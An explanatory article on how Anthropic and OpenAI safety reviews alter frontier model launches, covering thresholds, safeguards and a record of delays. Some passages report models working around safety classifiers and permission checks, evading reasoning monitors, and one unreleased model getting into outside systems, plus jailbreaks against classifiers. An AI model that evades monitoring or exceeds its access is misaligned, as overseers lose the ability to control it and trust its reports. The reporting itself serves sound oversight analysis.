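# Why frontier AI safety reviews usually reshape launches instead of blocking them

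## What is a frontier safety review, and what outcomes can it have?

A frontier safety review is the process by which an AI company tests a new model for dangerous abilities and decides whether, and on what terms, to release it. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their reviews under policies they wrote themselves, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Parts of the process are now also subject to law, though the companies still make the launch decision internally. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice, and Anthropic keeps a similar document.

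These policies cover a narrow set of very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In publicly known cases, companies seldom refuse to launch a model after a review, and usually release it on altered terms.

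### From training to release

Anthropic's launch of September 1, 2026 is a convenient example because the company described it at length. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and covers a single new model with two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic trained the model on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. It then used a second stage, post-training, to turn the raw text predictor into an assistant that behaves the way the company wants. During this process it kept snapshots for testing, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers need that version because if a model refuses to discuss a virus, they can't tell whether it could have helped.

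The tests for dangerous abilities come next. Each helps determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new type.

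The results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. On two long automated tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, slightly above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a task about designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, though Anthropic doubts that this test reveals much about real viruses. Anthropic also had experts plan attacks with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model the top rating. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold. It found it hard to determine with full confidence whether the model crosses CB-1,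 so it treats the model as if it does.

Mythos 5.1 was stronger at cybersecurity than any model Anthropic had previously released. On AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress over a sustained period, and whether the model comes close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic answered no to both. METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models, reached findings consistent with those answers, although Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

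A threshold decision is a judgment that draws on scores but isn't determined by any single one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of the system card for the next version, calls these assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", though he adds that the vibes mostly lead to good decisions. His one firm objection concerns AI research, where METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. With the threshold at 2, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had been crossed.

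Reviewers then assess the safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or guarding it against theft. Fable 5.1 relies heavily on misuse classifiers, separate programs that read a model's inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. Testers inside and outside Anthropic tried to bypass the classifiers with jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat a model's protections, and the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also chose to let the classifiers block some harmless work, because the model's cyber skills had grown while the classifiers still needed improvement. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk. Anthropic rates it as "low, but still not negligible" for biological and chemical catastrophe.

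The next stage is a recommendation and then a decision, which OpenAI's policy describes in the most detail. Staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of danger: High, for abilities that significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that open a new route with no precedent. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report follows, covering the ways harm could occur, how well each safeguard works against them, and the remaining risk. The panel can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different terms or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

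Work on a model's safety continues after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run the model with tools. Misaligned behaviour here means the model acting against what its developers or users intend. OpenAI also amended the card on three dates in September. Developers can also loosen safeguards after launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page notes an update to an earlier model's biology safeguards that substantially reduced the number of harmless requests they block.

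### The scale of outcomes

A review can end in seven ways, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Outcome | What the company does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | Launches on the date and terms it intended | Neither |
| Added safeguards | Launches with stronger protections than it had planned or used before | Reshaping |
| Staged rollout | Releases to a small group first and to wider groups later | Reshaping |
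| Restricted access | Gives the model, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users | Reshaping |
| Delay | Launches later than intended, after dealing with a concern | Reshaping |
| Indefinite hold | Withholds the model until it meets stated conditions, with no date | Blocking |
| Cancellation | Gives up the launch for good | Blocking |

A launch counts as reshaped rather than blocked if the model eventually reaches users outside the company, however long the delay. If a model is still waiting, the wait counts as a delay when the company has said it will release the model and is working towards that. If the company has given neither a date nor a plan, the wait is an indefinite hold and counts as blocking. A hold is reclassified as a delay when the model is released, so the number of blocks can fall over time without anyone having decided anything differently.

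Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with added safeguards in May 2025. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard of deployment and security protections, before it had determined that the model needed them. A year later, the company used a different safeguard for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), questions on some risky topics go to an older, weaker model, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions.

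The launch of GPT-6 Astra combined a staged rollout with restricted access. OpenAI announced beforehand that it would open the most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

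A company can also pause training over safety concerns, which does not by itself count as blocking a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Some cases are hard to place on the scale, especially Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, though it published a full *System Card* (2026) for it. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer such capabilities to everybody once it had strong enough safeguards, and in June it did so with Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the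 public*, writes that the company had at first considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. On the scale above, this case counts as restricted access, and therefore as reshaping, because outside organisations had the model from the start. A critic could fairly say that the general public was blocked for two months.

The scale covers only outcomes of a company's own safety review, so it excludes stops imposed from outside. For example, three days after the June launch, a US government export-control directive led to the suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

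### Models, products and internal use

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A product is something people use that runs on a model, and several products with different terms can run on the same weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 went to everyone, with safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and went only to vetted partners in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs, which every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use. One review therefore led to a general release with safeguards, a restricted release, and a product that lets a much larger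 group use the restricted version for a single task. Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos in November and invited organisations to apply for the less restricted version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Release also differs from internal deployment, in which a company's own staff and systems use a model. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff use heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing. Model 2 is therefore not a cancelled launch, but it shows that a company can use a model heavily without releasing it. A company could also keep using a model internally after blocking its launch.

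Withholding a model from release prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still act against its developers' wishes or be stolen. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after one of its unreleased models got into outside systems during internal testing. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

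Anthropic and OpenAI both review some models before their own staff can use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and has a section on review before internal deployment. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use, limited who could use it internally at first, and paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards.

### Two explanations for the pattern

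One possible reason so many reviews end in the middle of the scale is that the reviewers think the launches should go ahead. They examine the safeguards, judge the residual risk acceptable, and say so. On this account, refusals are rare because a developer can nearly always find terms on which release is reasonable, such as a stricter classifier or fewer users.

The other explanation is that the reviewers have no veto, meaning they cannot stop a launch that the company's executives want. Knowing this, a panel that would have preferred to say no settles for a tighter filter or a short delay. The published outcome could look exactly the same under either explanation.

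OpenAI's policy can be read favourably or sceptically. The Safety Advisory Group is to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risks. Someone who trusts the reviewers will see this as ordinary good engineering, since there is no reason to disrupt a launch more than the danger requires. A sceptic will notice that none of the group's three formal findings is a plain no, and that even the least favourable comes with proposals for how to proceed. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 can also be read both ways. The company says it tuned the safeguards cautiously in order to release the model "both safely and quickly", so speed was an acknowledged aim, but that sentence alone doesn't show whether pursuing speed made the release less safe.

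Both explanations can hold for one launch. For example, a panel might find a model's biology safeguards sound but want two more months of work on the cyber safeguards, then accept a launch in which only vetted testers get the cyber functions. The panel has then made an honest risk judgment about biology and a concession about cyber. A panel that is satisfied with all the safeguards may still have had no power to refuse the launch. The missing veto then made no difference to that launch, but it might make a large difference to the next one.

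## How often have reviews changed, delayed or stopped a launch?

Between 2019 and December 2026, safety concerns altered at least twelve launches by OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the twelve was cancelled, and someone outside the company eventually used each model. The count includes only cases that the company or a named news organisation has described. This excludes rumours but favours companies that publish a lot about themselves, and seven of the twelve launches are Anthropic's.

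### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose, but withheld the full version at first because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It immediately published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing the text was and how easily software could detect it. In November it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

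OpenAI had no capability thresholds in 2019, so nothing required it to wait. But it had a practical reason to go slowly, because releasing GPT-2 meant publishing the weights, which OpenAI couldn't recall once people had copied them. GPT-2 looks harmless next to current models. One can see the nine-month delay as a false alarm, or as low-stakes practice for models that would deserve the caution.

Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude by about six months, though the evidence about why is thinner. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that Anthropic wasn't sure of the safety properties of such a new technology and wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so a six-month delay would have begun around September 2022,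 before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. On a later podcast, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he emphasized the fear of an arms race and called the decision "very commercially expensive".

Both accounts are Amodei's own, and he gave the first after his host asked him to answer a cynic who thinks Anthropic's mission is all marketing. He cited no test result, and a fear of starting a race is a judgment about competitors rather than a finding that a particular model is dangerous. The case counts as a delay for safety reasons, but it's weak evidence about how reviews work.

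### The "painful" delay of February 2025

The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much better documented. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, Amodei learned on Slack that senior members of the safety team were concerned that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

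The staff who test Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They set up in a hotel room with consultants from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm. Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep to the release date. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that after almost a week, the team found the model less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little later than expected.

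If the tests had gone the other way, the Responsible Scaling Policy would have required ASL-3 protections. Until those were ready, Anthropic would have had to take interim measures, such as weakening the model, blocking some of its answers or not releasing it at all. In the end, the review only delayed the launch, though Amodei still called the delay "painful". Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

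The dispute was over only three or four days, the difference between the 72 hours on offer and the week the work took. The chief executive, Amodei, insisted on the extra days, while the testers had volunteered to protect the schedule. That speaks well of him, if his account is accurate, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the testers had wanted a week and he had wanted 72 hours.

### Claude Mythos Preview

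Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the closest case on record to a blocked launch. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. Internal use began on February 24. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. In a later test described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel.

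The restricted release began on April 7 through a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted all of them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

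In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision to hold the model back from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The assessment under that policy found catastrophic risks to be low. For new types of biological and chemical weapons, it concluded that the risk would stay low even with general release, though with substantial uncertainty. The most restrictive outcome in the record therefore came from the company's discretion. Executives held back their best product when no rule required it, which counts in favour of their judgment. It is less reassuring about the policy, which on its own would apparently have allowed general release.

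According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Glasswing later grew by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. To prepare Fable 5, the public version, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It released Fable 5 on June 9, after the public had waited 63 days, and offered Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

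The government's export-control order of June 12, which is not part of this record, barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* instead traces the government's concern to a technique published on X on June 10. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and also interrupts more harmless coding work. The order thus led to a tighter safeguard that Anthropic's own review had not called for.

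### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something milder the same month. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-5.5, in April with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (OpenAI, 2026). It went further with GPT-5.6, whose classifiers can pause an answer in higher-risk cases while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of request.

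The flagship version, Sol, fell short of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still limited access on June 26 to a small group, which The Next Web (2026) put at roughly 20 partners, each individually approved by the US government. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*) that it shared names and the government gave feedback. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (TechSpot, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the request followed concerns in two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

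OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for the slow start. The government requested it, and OpenAI was itself uncertain because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, so it paired stronger safeguards with a phased release. The government's request was probably the main reason. In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from defenders, among others. It called the limited preview a short-term step and the best route to wide availability within weeks.

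OpenAI announced on July 7 that the public launch would follow on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. In between, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the situation, that the administration had given permission for the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that no such permission exists and that release timing rests "entirely with the companies". The official pointed to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing.

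Formally, OpenAI chose to delay GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. But two weeks before the preview, the same government had in effect taken Anthropic's best models off the market, so it is hard to treat OpenAI's decision as a free choice. The stronger safeguards can be attributed to OpenAI's review, but most of the thirteen-day delay was due to the government.

### Delays with other causes

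Many models are late for ordinary reasons. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in the same article that by May 2025 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all fallen behind their projected dates for new versions of their largest models. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 Behemoth, the biggest model in its Llama series, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk had promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but it arrived in February 2025. TechCrunch speculated that the slip reflected shrinking gains from larger training runs. Nobody presented the Behemoth or Grok 3 delay as a safety decision.

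Google's first Gemini launch is harder to classify. The Information reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed it because the model handled some non-English questions unreliably. When Google announced Gemini that month, it held back the largest version, Ultra, until February, citing trust and safety checks and further tuning. Some of those two months may have been a safety delay, but it's impossible to tell how much from Google's explanation, so Ultra is not among the twelve.

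Companies also stage rollouts because they are short of computing power, and these limits can easily be mistaken for safety measures. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks at first and planned to restore it permanently when capacity allowed. OpenAI planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips and limited it to select customers while capacity grew.

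Companies may also attribute a delay to safety when it has another cause. A company whose model disappoints has a reason to say that it is taking extra care, and sceptics have long suspected that talk of danger serves to make the technology seem more powerful. A safety explanation is most credible when it includes a stated concern, a described test and a result. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case has all three, while the case of the first Claude has only the stated concern.

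### The record from 2019 to 2026

The dates below are for the launch or the decision that delayed it. The last row covers a training run, which is not one of the twelve launches.

| Model | Company | Date | What changed | Length of delay | Final outcome | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | Smaller versions came out first | Nearly nine months | Full release, November 2019 | OpenAI |
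| First Claude | Anthropic | 2022 | Anthropic postponed release | Roughly six months | Release, March 2023 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Extra tests for bioweapons risk | Under a week of testing | General release | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | ASL-3 protections | None disclosed | General release | Anthropic |
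| gpt-oss, with weights anyone can download | OpenAI | July 2025 | Extra safety tests | About three weeks | Release, August 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Vetted partners only | 63 days until a public model of its class | Never on general sale | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Stronger safeguards | None disclosed | General release | OpenAI |
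| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | New classifiers; Mythos 5 for vetted partners | None disclosed | One public and one restricted version | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | June 2026 | Stronger safeguards; limited preview at the government's request | 13 days | General release, July 2026 | OpenAI; Axios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | Cautious classifiers; Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners | None disclosed | One public and one restricted version | Anthropic; Axios |
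| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Added monitoring; advanced cyber functions for vetted users first | About four weeks from pause to release | Staged release | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations | None disclosed | One public and one restricted version | Anthropic |
| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI | August 2026 | OpenAI paused training to strengthen safeguards | Not stated | Not a launch | eWeek |

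The delays have become shorter. The two longest, GPT-2 and the first Claude, date from before either company had a written policy on dangerous capabilities. No delay since 2025 has lasted more than about nine weeks, even counting the public's wait for a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Over the same period, companies turned to changing the terms of release. OpenAI in 2019 could only publish the weights or withhold them, but a company that runs a model on its own servers has an alternative to waiting, because it can filter answers, vet customers and tighten both later. Competition is another plausible reason for the shorter delays, since a delay puts a company further behind when rivals release new models every month or two. Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of these two explanations.

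### What share of launches changed?

A list of altered launches is hard to interpret without the unaltered ones. A reasonable denominator is every release by OpenAI or Anthropic in the twelve months to early December 2026 that was the company's most capable model at the time, including those the public couldn't use. Paired versions, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one release.

That gives eleven launches. OpenAI's six are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's five are Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the three Fable and Mythos pairs. The rule leaves out smaller and specialised models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for an image generator and a voice model, among others, and counting all of these would make the denominator much larger while adding little information about frontier risk. The rule also leaves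 out OpenAI's point updates to GPT-6 after September. Including them could raise or lower the share.

At least seven of the eleven launches came with a disclosed safety change: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos Preview and the three pairs. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, did not. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes its safeguards as largely the same as before. If the remaining three, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, also brought new safeguards, the total would be ten. None of the eleven was refused, and only two, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, had a disclosed delay to the model itself.

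The 64% depends heavily on what counts as a change. A company can claim its "strongest safeguards to date" at nearly any launch, and OpenAI used much the same words for GPT-5.6 two months after GPT-5.5. The 5.1 and 5.2 pairs mostly continued an arrangement that Anthropic had set up in June. A stricter count would include only launches where the company added a substantially new restriction or the public had to wait. Four of the eleven would qualify: Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. All four fall between April and September 2026, when the models' cyber skills were rising quickly, so the yearly average doesn't show how sharply the rate increased.

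The share also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and three more Gemini 4 models between November 10 and 18. If none of those four launches involved a disclosed safety change, adding them would lower the share to seven in fifteen, a little under half. Adding launches by xAI and Meta would change it again. "About two-thirds" is therefore a fair description of recent practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not across the industry.

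The largest gap in the count is models that companies dropped without saying so publicly. A model that never launches needs no system card or launch announcement, so a refusal is much less likely to become public than an added classifier. Companies can also change a launch without disclosing it, for example by moving an unannounced date. Some safety decisions are made too early to look like changes to a launch. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is weaker at cyberattacks than its general ability would suggest, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. Seven in eleven is therefore a minimum for changes, and the zero for refusals covers only models that reached somebody outside the company.

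## How do company safety policies turn a danger finding into safeguards?

Under the large AI companies' safety policies, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. When a company finds a model dangerous, then, the policy usually requires its engineers to build protections before release and seldom forbids the release itself.

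### What a finding sets off at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the required safeguards depend on the kind of danger. A model rates High in biology and chemistry if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft and, before giving outside users access, add safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity carries the same requirements, and before OpenAI's staff use the model on a large scale, the company must also add safeguards against it acting on its own. For a High rating in AI research, the only specific requirement is protection from theft.

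A Critical rating makes the requirements apply earlier, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It is also the only rating that requires OpenAI to "halt further development", which it must do until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified those safeguards. A separate rule requires the safeguards to be adequate, and OpenAI judges that too.

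OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the revision. In a single announcement on September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, said that safeguards at that level must cover harm from both malicious users and the model itself, and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

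The steps between a finding and a release are much the same at either level:

1. Staff identify the plausible ways the ability could lead to severe harm in the planned launch.
2. For each of these, they choose safeguards that already exist or that someone has to build.
3. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and a score it has to reach.
4. They report to the Safety Advisory Group, and return to step 2 if it isn't satisfied.

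By default, a company refuses to release a model until this list is finished, which is one reason launches are delayed. Once the list is finished, the company can release the model, and the list is often short. OpenAI expects most launches to need few new safeguards because earlier ones carry over. It starts work on new ones when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so engineers may have done much of the work before the formal finding. This fits the recent record, in which safeguards changed far more often than launch dates did.

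A conditional policy can still force a refusal if it requires a safeguard the company can't provide. For example, protecting a model's weights against the best-resourced government hackers may be beyond any AI company for years.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The early policies were stricter on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

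Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, it plans to extend those protections to more kinds of requests and advise governments on detecting such threats.

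The industry recommendation for that second case is much harder to meet. It would probably require security at about level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, a level meant to defend against very capable state attackers. Anthropic states that it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. So the requirement most likely to be unachievable, and therefore to force a stop, is in the half of the policy that doesn't bind the company.

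Version 3.4 has four thresholds: known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, which may help explain why Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking skills did not come from the policy.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold in testing triggers a response plan that needs internal approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong. Under the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of the misuse levels can go on general release only after the company accepts a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe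 to deploy in a given context. Under the framework's first version, from May 2024, if a model got ahead of its safeguards, the company could pause development or deployment, or it could add protocols such as more precise tests.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had the clearest rule for stopping a model. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta rated it high risk and would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and no safeguard could fix that in the planned release, Meta rated it critical and would stop development. So a model stops being critical once Meta's engineers find a safeguard that works. Google DeepMind and Meta may both have changed their terms since 2025.

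| Policy | Before release | During development | Does any finding force a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards at High and Critical | Security at High; sufficient safeguards at Critical | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons risks | Monitoring, security research and published risk reports | Only for models that can automate AI research, and only in two situations involving rivals |
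| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An accepted safety case | Security against theft; safety cases for some large internal uses | Release waits for the safety case |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release at high risk until the risk is moderate | Access for a few experts only at critical risk | Yes, at critical risk, if no safeguard works |

### How much safety is sufficient?

OpenAI's process depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't define this standard with a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe. The company's own advisory group and leaders apply the test, so in practice OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

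The framework is more specific about what evidence counts. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that these users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It needs at least one of these arguments for each known route to harm. For a misaligned model, the framework lists five possible arguments, including that the model can't act alone and that human and AI oversight would catch it.

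The argument from trustworthy users helps explain why reviews usually reshape launches instead of blocking them. The safeguards OpenAI lists under this argument include identity checks and release to gradually wider groups, so restricted access and staged rollout are ways to meet the policy's requirements. A reviewer who doubts that a classifier is strong enough for the general public can therefore recommend a launch to vetted users.

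OpenAI also lists ways to measure safeguards, such as how much effort testers need to break one and how quickly the company fixes a new jailbreak. The framework sets no pass marks, so staff choose them for each launch. On one set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the framework gives no way to tell whether 91.5% is enough, or how much of the remaining 8.5% the other layers of protection have to stop.

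OpenAI also has some leeway because its policy requires only one good argument per route. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers instruct it to try. OpenAI relies mainly on Astra being better aligned than its predecessor, with monitoring as an extra layer. If the policy had required every layer to hold up under attack, this finding might have blocked the launch.

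The lack of a stated standard drew early criticism. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards say almost nothing about the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same revision as strengthening the requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk.

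Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI previously measured safeguards by rerunning its tests for dangerous abilities on the protected model. It reasonably came to see this as flawed, because a model that refuses a test question may still comply with a determined attacker. Examining each safeguard separately is better engineering, but it also replaces a score that could come out too high with an overall judgment that is much harder for outsiders to dispute.

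Anthropic acknowledges that it has the same difficulty. In its industry recommendations, it asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, but concedes that companies may differ greatly over what good risk assessment looks like. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

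### When testers can't rule a threshold out

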